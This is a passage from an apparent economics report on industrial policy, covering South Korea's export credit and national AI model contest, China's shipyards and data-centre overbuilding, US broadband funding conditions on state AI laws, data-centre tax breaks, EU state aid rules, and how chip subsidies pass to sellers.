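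Export sales were a good test because they were hard to fake. Foreign buyers spent their own money and had no reason to help a Korean firm impress a ministry. To get a cheap loan, an exporter typically showed a letter of credit, which is a promise of payment from the foreign buyer's bank. The exporter then had to bring the foreign currency home through government-controlled banks. In the compliance condition, g was therefore high. Lobbying didn't help, because the customers who decided the result were abroad.

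Firms could still exploit the rules. Some sold abroad at a loss and made up the difference at home, where import barriers kept prices high. Exporters could also import materials duty-free, with a generous allowance for waste, and sell the leftovers at home. But even a firm that exported at a loss had to make something that foreigners would buy.

In 1973 Park's government began directing cheap credit to heavy industry: steel and other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) uses difference-in-differences to compare these industries with the rest of South Korean manufacturing before and after 1973. The targeted industries grew faster during the drive, and they kept their gains after Park was assassinated in 1979 and the government wound the policy down. Industries that bought their products also benefited. Lane's case is stronger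 because Park acted largely in response to the withdrawal of American troops, which made him want an arms industry, and not because these industries were about to grow quickly anyway.

But officials copied Japan's path and picked sectors in which they thought South Korea could succeed, so some of the growth might have come without government support. The other industries also lost credit and workers to the favoured ones, so the gap between the two groups overstates the true gain. Lane's comparison also measures the combined effect of loans, tax breaks and protection. No group of South Korean firms received the same loans without having to perform, so his results can't show how much the discipline contributed. Amsden's claim that it was decisive rests on history and on comparisons with other countries.

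Kim, Lee and Shin (2021), in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, found that output grew faster in targeted industries and regions and that individual plants became more productive. But capital and labour were so badly divided among those plants that the industries' overall productivity rose no faster than elsewhere. The government was also not always strict. In August 1972 it froze firms' debts to informal lenders and made the lenders wait years for repayment at lower interest, whether or not the borrower had exported anything. Where Park was strict, he relied on powers that a democracy lacks. His government had arrested leading businessmen in 1961, and every large firm depended on banks it controlled.

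### Trade rules and the shipyards of China

Most governments can no longer legally use this test. Since 1995, the WTO's subsidies agreement has prohibited subsidies that depend on exporting, except in the poorest countries. It also prohibits subsidies that depend on using domestic goods instead of imported ones. A complaining country doesn't have to prove that such a subsidy harmed it, and a government that loses the case must withdraw the subsidy. Enforcement has weakened since December 2019, because the WTO's appeals body no longer has enough members to hear cases, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing.

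The agreement covers goods, and online access to an AI model probably counts as a service, so a government might have more freedom to reward foreign sales of AI. But chips are goods, so the second prohibition would apply to a grant that required an AI developer to buy locally made ones.

China's shipbuilding policy is an example of a government subsidising an industry without dropping firms that fall behind. From the mid-2000s, central and local governments offered new shipyards cheap land and easy licensing, and subsidised production and investment. Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Bin Zahur estimated the effects in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, first circulated in 2019. They couldn't observe most of the subsidies, so they inferred them from the yards' behaviour. If new yards keep opening when their likely profits would not cover the cost of entry, someone else must be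 paying part of that cost.

China's share of the world market rose sharply, but over the long run the shipyards' extra profits equalled only about 18% of government spending. Subsidies for entry did the most damage, because they drew in small, inefficient yards that stood idle when demand collapsed after 2008. Subsidies for production and investment worked better. The government stopped approving new yards in 2009 and later favoured yards on an official list. The researchers estimate that directing the money to more productive yards would have avoided much of the waste.

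Like South Korea's exporters, many of these yards sold to foreign buyers. Export sales give officials good information about which firms are competitive, but officials can use it to discipline firms only if they withdraw support from the weak ones.

### South Korea's contest for a national AI model

In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a contest to build a foundation model, an AI model that companies can adapt to many uses. The ministry wanted a model that South Korea could run without depending on foreign firms and that performed about 95% as well as the world's best. TechCrunch reported in September that the government had pledged 530 billion won, or about $390 million. The ministry chose five teams, led by Naver's cloud business, NCSoft's NC AI, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. It planned to cut the number of teams to two.

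The main prize is the use of chips that the government rents. By the second half of 2026 each surviving team was to have about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 processors, up from about 768 in the first half. An official put the cost at about 40 billion won per team for six months (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). The total for three teams, 120 billion won, is about what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spend in an hour.

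The first cut came in January 2026. Benchmarks, standard tests of what a model can do, counted for 40 of 100 points. Ten outside experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs and gave up to 35 points, and 49 specialist users, including founders of AI start-ups, gave up to 25. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that LG led in all three categories and scored 90.2, compared with an average of 79.7.

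The ministry had planned to remove one team but removed two. NC AI fell short on the benchmarks. Naver Cloud passed them, but the ministry disqualified it for reusing other developers' encoders, the parts of a model that turn images or sound into numbers the rest of the model can process. According to Digital Today, the vision encoder came from Qwen, an open-source model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver had kept the encoder's weights, the numbers Alibaba had set in training.

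### Whether the "from scratch" rule came too late

The ministry says the rule existed from the start. Its call for proposals asked for models whose makers did everything from design to the main training, not models adapted from foreign ones. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said teams could use open-source tools but had to clear the weights and retrain with their own data. In Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), he adds that the guidelines contained examples, that the ministry had explained the requirement at information sessions, and that as far as he knew Naver never asked whether the encoders were allowed. Naver sent an explanation after the controversy began, but the evaluation was already under way and the ministry didn't count it.

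Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part was a minor share of the project. The licence allowed the reuse. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University thought the ministry was asking the wrong question, because independence depends on the right to modify and run a model rather than on who trained each part. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University found the disqualification predictable, given the aim of avoiding technological dependence, but said the government might need to define independence as concretely as possible.

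Reusing trained weights is a cheap way to improve a model, but it leaves the team less able to rebuild that part itself. Naver doesn't seem to have been trying to game the measure, because its own technical report mentioned the encoders. It seems to have read the rule more loosely than the judges did. The call ruled out models made by adapting a foreign one, and a reasonable engineer could think this didn't cover a home-trained model with a borrowed encoder.

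The ministry implicitly accepted that the boundary was unclear when, after the cut, Ryu promised more detailed guidelines on what "from scratch" meant, possibly with graded scores instead of pass or fail. The rule did identify a real departure from the contest's purpose, but the ministry explained it in enough detail only after deciding the result. An unclear rule raises q, the chance of punishing a firm that meant to comply. The ministry could have answered the teams' questions in writing before they began training, with very little effort.

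### Firms that would not come back

With only three teams left, the ministry opened a fourth place to any qualified company, including the two it had just removed. This kept up the number of rivals, but critics objected that the government had changed its rules. Naver Cloud and NC AI declined to try again, as did Kakao, another large internet company, which had failed to win a place in 2025.

Naver said only that it accepted the decision, but the stakes may explain its choice. Its parent company had revenue of about 10.7 trillion won in 2024, so chips worth 40 billion won equal roughly a day and a half of sales. A second public defeat could easily have hurt its reputation by more than the chips were worth. A contest with a modest prize can therefore lose the firms that have the most resources.

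Motif Technologies, a start-up that had also failed in 2025, filled the fourth slot. In August it scored highest on the benchmarks but came last overall. The ministry at first published only averages and gaps. It released the teams' scores on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) gives the totals, and *독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 2차 평가 SKT 1위…업스테이지·LG 뒤이어* (송) gives the split of the benchmark points.

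| Team | Global index (25) | Korean benchmarks (15) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, produces the global index and gave Motif's model 47 points and LG's 31. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, describes Motif's complaint that the ministry had shrunk this 16-point lead to about four. The published scores suggest that the ministry simply divided each index score by four, because the index was worth 25 points out of 100.

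This choice of formula decided who was eliminated. If the ministry had given the best model all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have finished with 78.9 and LG with 77.7, and LG would have lost its place. Neither formula is obviously right. The ministry said it had agreed on the criteria with the teams, and that none of them objected when it sent out the final version.

Motif also asked why the experts preferred the model with the lowest index score, and whether the users knew whose model they were testing. Users who recognise LG or SK Telecom may trust those companies' models more. At the results briefing on 18 August, before Motif objected, Ryu had said Motif's technology was outstanding but its model rated lower on usability. After the objection, the ministry defended the weight it had given to practical use. The agency running the evaluation rejected the objection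 on 10 September. ZDNet Korea reported that the ministry would explain the reasons to Motif separately. Motif had already said it would not rejoin whatever the outcome, and would go on developing frontier models without the government.

Some people in the industry suspected that one or more models had been tuned to the benchmarks. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Scores can still influence what companies work on in less obvious ways. LG's model had the weakest benchmark results in August, and by November LG had released a new version that it said performed more than 70% better across 24 measures. 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, notes that LG did the measuring itself and that the new version supports two languages instead of ten. LG may have had other reasons to drop eight languages,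 but one would expect the same change from a company shifting effort towards what the judges score.

The teams also had more influence over the test than contestants should. In January, ten of the benchmark points came from tests tailored to each team by agreement, and LG and Upstage got full marks on theirs. The ministry has been discussing the criteria for the final with the three finalists. Consulting them helps prevent another dispute like Naver's, but each firm has an interest in arguing for criteria that suit its strengths.

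### The final, and a larger prize beside it

The ministry will choose the final two teams in February 2027. In early October, the Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) gave the original plan of choosing them by the end of 2026. But Reuters, in The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*, cites the ministry for February, and reports from later in October and November give the same month. As of early December 2026, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were all still competing.

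By then the government had lost some faith in the format. In August Ryu said the gap between the Korean models and the world's best had narrowed since the first round. In October he said it had widened since April, when Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model. The contest had kept ranking the teams against one another while all of them fell further behind the best models. Ryu said experts and companies agreed that the country could not catch up by dividing chips among competitors and had to concentrate them.

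The government therefore plans a separate frontier programme, starting in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won of state investment. Most of it would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin processors, and participating firms would have to raise matching private money. The ministry intends to choose a lead developer by competitive tender, which would again leave the government dependent on one firm. The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. According to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026), the ministry received 4.6 trillion won for processors, data and training people, though some of that may be for other programmes.

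This makes it hard for the three remaining teams to know what they are competing for. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* quotes Ryu as saying that the application guidelines had always allowed the government to adjust or suspend support. As with Intel's grant, a promise is worth less to firms when the government can change it, and in a contest this also makes each extra point worth less. In Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee Seong-yeop also doubts that anyone would use the contest's winning models once a better Korean one existed.

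On the other hand, the ministry intends to give the two finalists priority in the frontier programme, whose budget is more than a hundred times the value of one team's chips for six months. Even a small improvement in a firm's chances of getting that money could be worth more than the original prize. The teams therefore have a strong reason to improve their models before February, and an equally strong reason to try to influence the judges.

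## Steering local governments

Provinces, states and cities give firms many of their subsidies, and local officials' goals often differ from the central government's. Texas school districts, for example, had little reason to refuse a needless tax break when the state bore most of the cost. To get better decisions from local governments, a central government has to change what they gain from a project or how much of the cost they bear.

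### Why a locally sensible project can be a national loss

Suppose a project costs C, and the local government pays a share s of it. The local area gains b, and the whole country, including that area, gains v. The local government builds if b ≥ sC, but the country is better off only if v ≥ C.

Suppose a data centre costs 100 and has a local benefit of b = 30 and a national benefit of v = 60. The local government pays 20% of the cost and the central government pays the rest. The local government builds it because it spends 20 to gain 30, but the country as a whole spends 100 to gain 60, a net loss of 40.

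Central governments contribute because local governments can also build too little. A power line that costs 100 might be worth 30 to the province that builds it and 130 to the country, but the province would refuse to build it if it had to pay the full 100. Under a matching grant, the central government adds a fixed amount for each unit the province spends, so the province might pay only 20 and go ahead. However, a grant at that rate would also get the data centre built.

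The local government makes the right decision on both projects if its share of the cost equals its share of the benefit, so that s = b/v. The condition b ≥ sC then simplifies to v ≥ C. For the data centre that share is 50%, and the local government won't pay 50 to gain 30. For the power line it is 23%, and the province builds. In practice the central government can't measure b and v for every project, so it sets one rate for a whole class of projects, and local governments propose the projects that benefit most from that rate.

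Promotion targets raise b for the officials who decide, because an official whose career depends on attracting investment gains from a finished data centre whether or not anyone uses it. Cheap loans from state banks lower the cost the official expects to bear, especially if the central government might take over the debt. The table starts from the correct 50% share and shows how each of these changes leads to the same bad data centre being built.

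| Change | Local gain | Cost the local government expects to bear | Does it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50 | No |
| Central government raises its grant to 80% of the cost | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Officials value the resulting promotion at 25 | 55 | 50 | Yes |
| A state bank lends the 50, with an even chance of a rescue | 30 | 25 | Yes |

The loss grows when local governments copy each other. If three provinces each build a data centre for the same customers, the country spends 300 to gain 60. Each province's bet that it would win those customers may still have been reasonable.

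### China's plan to move computing west

In 2022 China launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a project that encourages companies to build data centres in the west of the country. Western data centres would handle work that can wait, such as backups and offline analysis, while work that needs an instant answer stayed in the east (Yuan 2025, *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*). The main attraction was cheap power. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* gives solar prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west, against up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. At those extremes, a data centre drawing 50 megawatts around the clock would save about 105 million yuan a year by moving west.

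The central government also wanted to use wind and solar power that would otherwise go to waste. The largest clusters of data centres are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that these are among the regions where the most renewable power goes unused.

Local officials saw a chance to raise their region's output and their own standing, so they offered developers subsidies, reduced rents, tax breaks and help with housing. Beijing had not chosen Shaanxi as one of the plan's hubs, but the province built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks, hoping to become a hub. By 2024 China had 633 large data centres operating under the plan.

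The rush intensified after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review in March 2025 that developers had announced more than 500 AI data centre projects in 2023 and 2024 and finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* describes the 500 as "launched", which suggests hundreds of half-built sites, but construction may never have started on some of the announced projects.

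A data centre could make money even if nobody used its computers. Caiwei Chen's sources described operators who qualified for cheap electricity because they were building for AI, then sold it back to the grid at a higher price. An operator that bought power at 0.2 yuan per kilowatt-hour and resold it at 0.3 would earn almost 9 million yuan a year for every 10 megawatts its computers didn't use. Other operators used data centre projects to obtain land and state-backed loans, and left the buildings unused. A local government that wanted to report new investment had little reason to check whether the computers were being used.

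### Where the 80% figure comes from

The most widely repeated statistic about this boom is that up to 80% of China's new computing capacity is idle. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, EMARKETER and AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) all rely on one article by Caiwei Chen, so the many English-language reports share a single source. AIwire notes that Chen was citing Chinese news outlets, and she named two of them, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr.

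The 80% figure also covers only newly built capacity in early 2025, and "up to" makes it an upper limit. The claim of excess capacity is believable, because Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) had already described Chinese media investigations that found too much capacity and exaggerated demand forecasts. But 80% is a press estimate and a poor basis for calculations.

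A more recent official figure is very different. According to Study Times, a newspaper published by the Communist Party's Central Party School, 71.4% of data centre racks nationwide were in use at the end of June 2026, as reported in The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026).

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Up to 80% unused | Newly built computing capacity, early 2025 |
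| 20% to 30% used | The emptiest western data centres |
| 71.4% occupied | Racks nationwide, June 2026 |

These figures can all be true. If the new AI centres held 10% of the country's racks and only a fifth of those were in use, the other centres would need 77% occupancy for the average to be 71.4%.

Occupied racks may also be underused. Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, argues in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) that a chip can be installed in a rack and belong to a customer without steadily doing productive work. Suppose customers have rented 80% of the equipment in the occupied racks and keep it busy half the time. Then 0.714 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 29%, of total capacity is doing useful work.

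### A shortage and a surplus at the same time

By late 2026 China had too little advanced computing capacity and too much lower-grade capacity. Xie Rendong of Tencent's cloud business said at the same Shanghai conference as Zheng that demand was growing three times as fast as supply, and that rentals of computing power had risen 62% in a year. Tencent sells computing power, so it benefits from describing demand as strong. But *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang 2026) also describes shortages of advanced capacity, while some lower-grade capacity goes unused because of incompatible software and poor scheduling.

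One kind of data-centre capacity often can't replace another. Training a large model takes thousands of fast chips linked closely together, which scattered small centres with slower chips can't provide. Answering users' questions takes fewer chips per task but has to be fast, which favours centres near the big eastern cities. Some western sites lack the fibre-optic cables to move the data. According to SemiAnalysis research cited by The Korea Times, many older buildings can't physically support AI servers and are expensive to convert.

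Local governments made the mismatch worse by buying hardware before they had customers. Study Times complained that some centres built by local state companies had bought mid- and low-end chips that could not keep up with newer models. A target for the number of centres or total calculations per second rewards these purchases as much as useful ones, just as Chinese bus subsidies paid for an extra centimetre of length.

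Sixth Tone is more hopeful and compares the idle centres to the optical fibre that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s and that later users bought cheaply. It mentions a new centre in Zhengzhou that reportedly gave local technology firms free compute vouchers. The comparison fits the buildings and power connections better than the chips, because fibre still works after ten years of neglect, while a chip that was already too weak for new models in 2024 will be worth very little by the time demand catches up.

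### What Beijing has tried

The central government has tried to restrict new building directly. It restated that data centres should use at least 60% of their capacity, and it barred new large centres in cities where existing ones run below 50%. The second rule makes a city bear some of the consequences of its earlier mistakes. But both thresholds are sharp cutoffs, and a city at 48% could reach 50% by having a state company rent some idle machines. The rule therefore needs to measure useful work, which is harder to fake than a rental contract.

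Better monitoring may help by showing Beijing which computing centres are empty, but it doesn't give mayors any reason to stop building them. A national platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities by the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). It could assign work to 110,000 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second), about 7% of the AI computing capacity China reported. In September 2026 the industry ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide (China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026)).

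DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026) reports that a plan published in July 2026 requires developers to coordinate new data centres with renewable power projects. This might reduce waste of wind and solar power, but it could also encourage provinces to build data centres as an excuse for more wind farms. Beijing has also introduced electricity discounts for centres that use Chinese chips, which lower running costs and make excess capacity cheaper to keep.

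President Xi Jinping has criticised the duplication. In July 2025 he asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and he repeated the warning in October 2026 on a visit to a computing hub in Inner Mongolia. Frank Chen's *Backlash vs boom* (2026) reports that between those two speeches, the coastal town of Shatian announced a 100 billion yuan computing park on a barren island, and the county of Jiashan opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data centre. Xi's speeches carry a lot of weight, but officials still hear that AI is a national priority, and the central planning commission expects 4 trillion yuan of investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030.

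Beijing may take over more of the construction. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров, чтобы вытеснить Nvidia* relays a Bloomberg report of a plan, still at an early stage in June 2026, for a national network costing about 2 trillion yuan. State telecoms companies would run most of the network, which would connect scattered data centres by 2028. If central bodies chose the sites and paid for the network, the difference between sC and C would disappear. But the central government would then lose local officials' knowledge of their land, power and customers.

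Debt policy has the opposite effect. According to official figures, local governments' hidden debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion two years later, while Beijing was replacing such debt with official local government bonds. Local governments still owe money on those bonds, but the swap eases their payments, and officials may reasonably expect the same help with debts from empty data centres.

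### How much damage local competition does

The broadest quantitative study of Chinese local industrial policy is *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* by Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu (2025). They used large language models to analyze about three million documents that central, provincial and municipal governments issued between 2000 and 2022, and to identify each industrial policy's target industry, its tools and whether the government was supporting or restraining the industry. They then combined this with data on firms and traced how policies passed down from Beijing and spread between regions. They identify industry-wide overcapacity and badly located production as possible drawbacks of the system.

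The study shows how common the pattern is, but it is a limited guide to data centres. A policy document records what a government announced, which it may never have funded. Local governments also choose industries they already expect to grow, so growth after an announcement doesn't prove that the policy worked. The documents in the study end just as the AI boom begins.

*Local Protectionism, Market Structure, and Social Welfare* (Barwick, Cao and Li, 2021) estimates the cost of one form of local competition in China's car market. It compares sales in neighbouring counties on either side of provincial borders, where buyers are similar. Cars made by state-owned companies and joint ventures sold much better in their home province, and the paper attributes most of this difference to local protection, such as subsidies for local brands. The protection led consumers to buy cars they liked less,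 which cost them an estimated 21.9 billion yuan, or 41% of the subsidies.

### Broadband money and state AI laws

The US government has been using federal funding to discourage states from regulating AI in ways the Trump administration considers too burdensome. An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws and to make states with such laws ineligible for some of their federal broadband money (Federal Register, 2025). The order also told other agencies to consider attaching similar terms to their own grants. Under those terms, a state could keep such a law if it agreed not to enforce it for the duration of the grant.

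The broadband money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion. Nearly half of that, about $21 billion, will not go to building networks, partly because the Trump administration introduced cost-cutting rules, as Broadband Breakfast's *Non-Deployment Funds Unlikely to be Clawed Back, Experts Say* (2026) explains. The order targets this $21 billion, which states had hoped to spend on things like helping people get online.

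Commerce has been slow to carry out the order. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD for Commerce, postponed the guidance five days before its deadline of 11 March 2026 (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*). In June its head promised guidance "this summer" (Roll Call 2026, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*). In September the agency said some of the $21 billion would go to connecting homes and businesses that earlier bidding had left out (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). At the end of that month it had still not said how states could use the rest, and six senators from both parties wrote to complain (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

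The threat of losing this money influenced state lawmakers before there was a rule. Missouri stands to receive $900 million. In April 2026 its lawmakers hesitated over a bill that would have ensured that a person or company was always liable for harm caused by AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Louisiana representatives dropped or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them that the White House opposed the bills. NTIA's chief of staff had said the agency wanted to target only a "handful" of laws, but lawmakers couldn't know which. If Missouri's bill had a 10% chance of being targeted, the expected loss was $90 million. Publishing a list of targeted laws would have reassured every state that wasn't on it, so the delay has probably made the threat more effective.

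The Justice Department has also challenged one state law in court. In April 2026 it joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). It objects partly that the law exempts AI systems meant to increase diversity, which it sees as permission to discriminate (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to suspend it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The case is about the law itself, so it won't settle whether the federal government may withhold broadband money from a state that has such a law.

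### What the Constitution allows

The Supreme Court set out the main test for federal funding conditions in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court allowed this, holding that the spending must serve the general welfare and that the conditions must be clear, relate to the funded programme, and not make states violate the Constitution. It added that financial pressure could at some point become compulsion, but South Dakota stood to lose less than half a percent of its budget.

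In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) the Court found such compulsion for the first time. Under the Affordable Care Act, states that refused to expand Medicaid, which pays for poor people's health care, could lose all their Medicaid money. Chief Justice Roberts called this threat "a gun to the head". The money typically made up more than 10% of a state's budget.

Missouri's $900 million is a one-time sum equal to a little under 2% of the state's annual budget of roughly $50 billion. That is several times the share at stake in *Dole* but far below the share in *NFIB*, so a coercion claim would probably fail. The condition's lack of clarity is a bigger problem. States joined BEAD years before anyone mentioned AI laws, and they still don't know which laws count as onerous. Under the order, the proposed national AI law should leave state child safety laws alone, but the section on broadband money has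 no such exception.

The connection to the programme is also weak. The administration seems to argue that state AI laws slow the growth of AI, which reduces demand for the fast networks that BEAD pays for. Brian McGrail, who advised the Commerce Department under President Biden, replies in Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026) that the BEAD law is about connecting homes and never mentions AI. By the administration's reasoning, NTIA could attach conditions about almost anything people do online. He also cites the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political importance.

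The most serious objection may be that the president added this condition, whereas *Dole* and *NFIB* were both about conditions written by Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed freeze on state AI laws that had also used broadband funding as leverage. Other presidential conditions have recently failed in court. Law360's *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement* reports that a federal judge in Rhode Island permanently barred the administration from tying public safety grants to states' help with immigration enforcement.

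Vague terms also encourage states to accept money and dispute the conditions later. In November 2026 California accepted $1.4 billion to build broadband networks, although consumer advocates feared the terms would undo its net neutrality rules (Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). Its regulator wrote to Commerce that the terms were vague and did not override state law. NTIA gave the letter little weight, according to Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*. If California and the federal government disagree about what the agreement requires, a court may have to decide.

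The administration has a reasonable policy argument about who bears the cost of state laws. AI developers sell the same models nationwide, so much of the cost of complying with Colorado's law may fall on people elsewhere. Colorado would then bear a small share of the cost and could regulate too much. Fifty different sets of rules are also harder for a start-up to follow than for Google. But people in other states can benefit too, if a developer makes a model safer everywhere to sell it in one state. In that case, each state would regulate too little.

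Either way, withholding broadband money is a clumsy correction. The size of the penalty doesn't depend on the harm a law causes. New Hampshire would lose nearly $200 million and Missouri $900 million for passing the same law. The people who would lose help getting online have no more influence over AI policy than anyone else in the state.

### States that compete for data centres

The federal government tries to restrain states' AI laws but does little to restrain their competition for AI data centres. More than 30 states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. The exemption is a big concession because chips and servers make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, and owners replace them every few years.

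Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and its official figures are unusually detailed. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's audit commission, reported that the sales tax exemption saved companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The industry supported about 74,000 jobs, but that includes jobs at suppliers and in building the centres. A typical large data centre needs up to 1,500 workers during construction and about 50 once it is running. At a sales tax rate of 6%, exempting $1 billion of equipment for one such centre costs $60 million, or $1.2 million for each permanent job. Virginia recovered about 48 cents in state revenue for every dollar of tax it gave up.

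The exemption does seem to affect where companies build. The same commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. That is far above the 2% to 25% that Bartik found plausible for typical incentives. The estimate is uncertain, but a high figure is plausible because data centres can serve customers from many places and the tax on their equipment is a large part of their costs. For the country as a whole, the exemption probably adds almost no investment, because most of what Virginia gained would otherwise have gone to another state.

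Virginia's counties have more reason to welcome the industry than the state does. They collect property tax on the buildings and computers, which provided up to 31% of local revenue in the places the commission examined, while the state gives up most of the sales tax. A county therefore has a large b and a small s, like a Chinese city with a central grant.

These programmes can also grow without a vote. Texas exempts a qualifying data centre from state sales tax if the owner invests $200 million and creates 20 jobs. The state Comptroller first expected the exemption to cost $130 million in the 2025 fiscal year and later raised the forecast to $1 billion. Unlike a grant programme, which would have run out of money, a tax exemption has no set budget.

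A state gains little by ending its subsidies alone. Suppose two states each value a data centre at 30 and are equally convenient for the company. If one offers 10, the other will offer 11, and the bidding continues until the winner has given away almost all of the 30. Both states would be better off if neither offered anything, but each would have to trust the other not to bid. The CHIPS Act made this competition worse by requiring applicants to have a state or local offer.

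### How the European Union limits the bidding

In the European Union, an outside authority, the European Commission, can stop such contests. The EU's treaty prohibits state aid that favours particular firms and distorts trade between member countries, with exceptions for purposes such as helping poor regions. A government that wants to give a large subsidy must notify the Commission and wait for approval. If it pays without permission and the aid breaks the rules, the Commission orders it to recover the money with interest.

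In the bidding example, a cap of 10 would leave the winning government with a gain of 20. The Commission can also set a higher cap for a poor region, giving it an advantage over rich ones. Criscuolo and colleagues used changes in these regional caps to measure the effect of British subsidies. The rules also reduce the permitted percentage for the part of an investment above €55 million, and again above €110 million. This fits the evidence that large firms respond less to subsidies.

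An outside authority can enforce a clawback even when the government that granted the subsidy doesn't want to recover the money. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect about €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland fought the order alongside Apple because it wanted to remain attractive to foreign companies. The EU's highest court ruled against both in 2024. China's fair competition review rules have similarly prohibited selective local subsidies since August 2024, but local authorities do much of the reviewing themselves.

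State aid control has drawbacks. The procedure for important European projects, which Schmitz criticised, takes years. When the Commission relaxes the rules to approve aid faster, rich countries benefit most. By January 2023, Germany and France accounted for 53% and 24% of the aid it had approved under its looser crisis rules.

The caps also don't limit offers from outside the EU. In 2023 the Commission began letting member governments match foreign subsidies in some green industries, and in January 2024 it approved €902 million of German support for a battery factory planned by the Swedish company Northvolt, which might otherwise have built in the United States. Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden fourteen months later. An AI developer could likewise threaten to build in Texas instead of Germany, and a European cap would then limit Germany's offer but not Texas's.

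## What scarce chips do to a subsidy

A data centre needs chips wherever a developer builds it, and a subsidy from Texas or Germany doesn't increase the supply. When subsidised developers compete for the same chips, the price rises and the seller keeps part of the subsidy.

### How the seller ends up with the money

Suppose a government pays chip buyers *s* dollars per chip. Sellers receive the price *p*, and buyers pay *p* − *s*. Let *h* be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers raise output when *p* rises by 1%. Let *e* be the size of the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut purchases when *p* − *s* rises by 1%.

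When the subsidy begins, the price rises by some amount Δ*p*. Sellers respond by raising output by a proportion *h* × Δ*p*/*p*. Buyers' own cost falls by *s* − Δ*p*, so they want to buy more by a proportion *e* × (*s* − Δ*p*)/*p*. The market balances when the two increases are equal, which means *h* × Δ*p* = *e* × (*s* − Δ*p*), or

Δ*p* = *s* × *e*/(*e* + *h*).

Sellers therefore keep a share *e*/(*e* + *h*) of the subsidy. If *e* is 1 and *h* is 0.2, they keep 1/1.2, or 83%.

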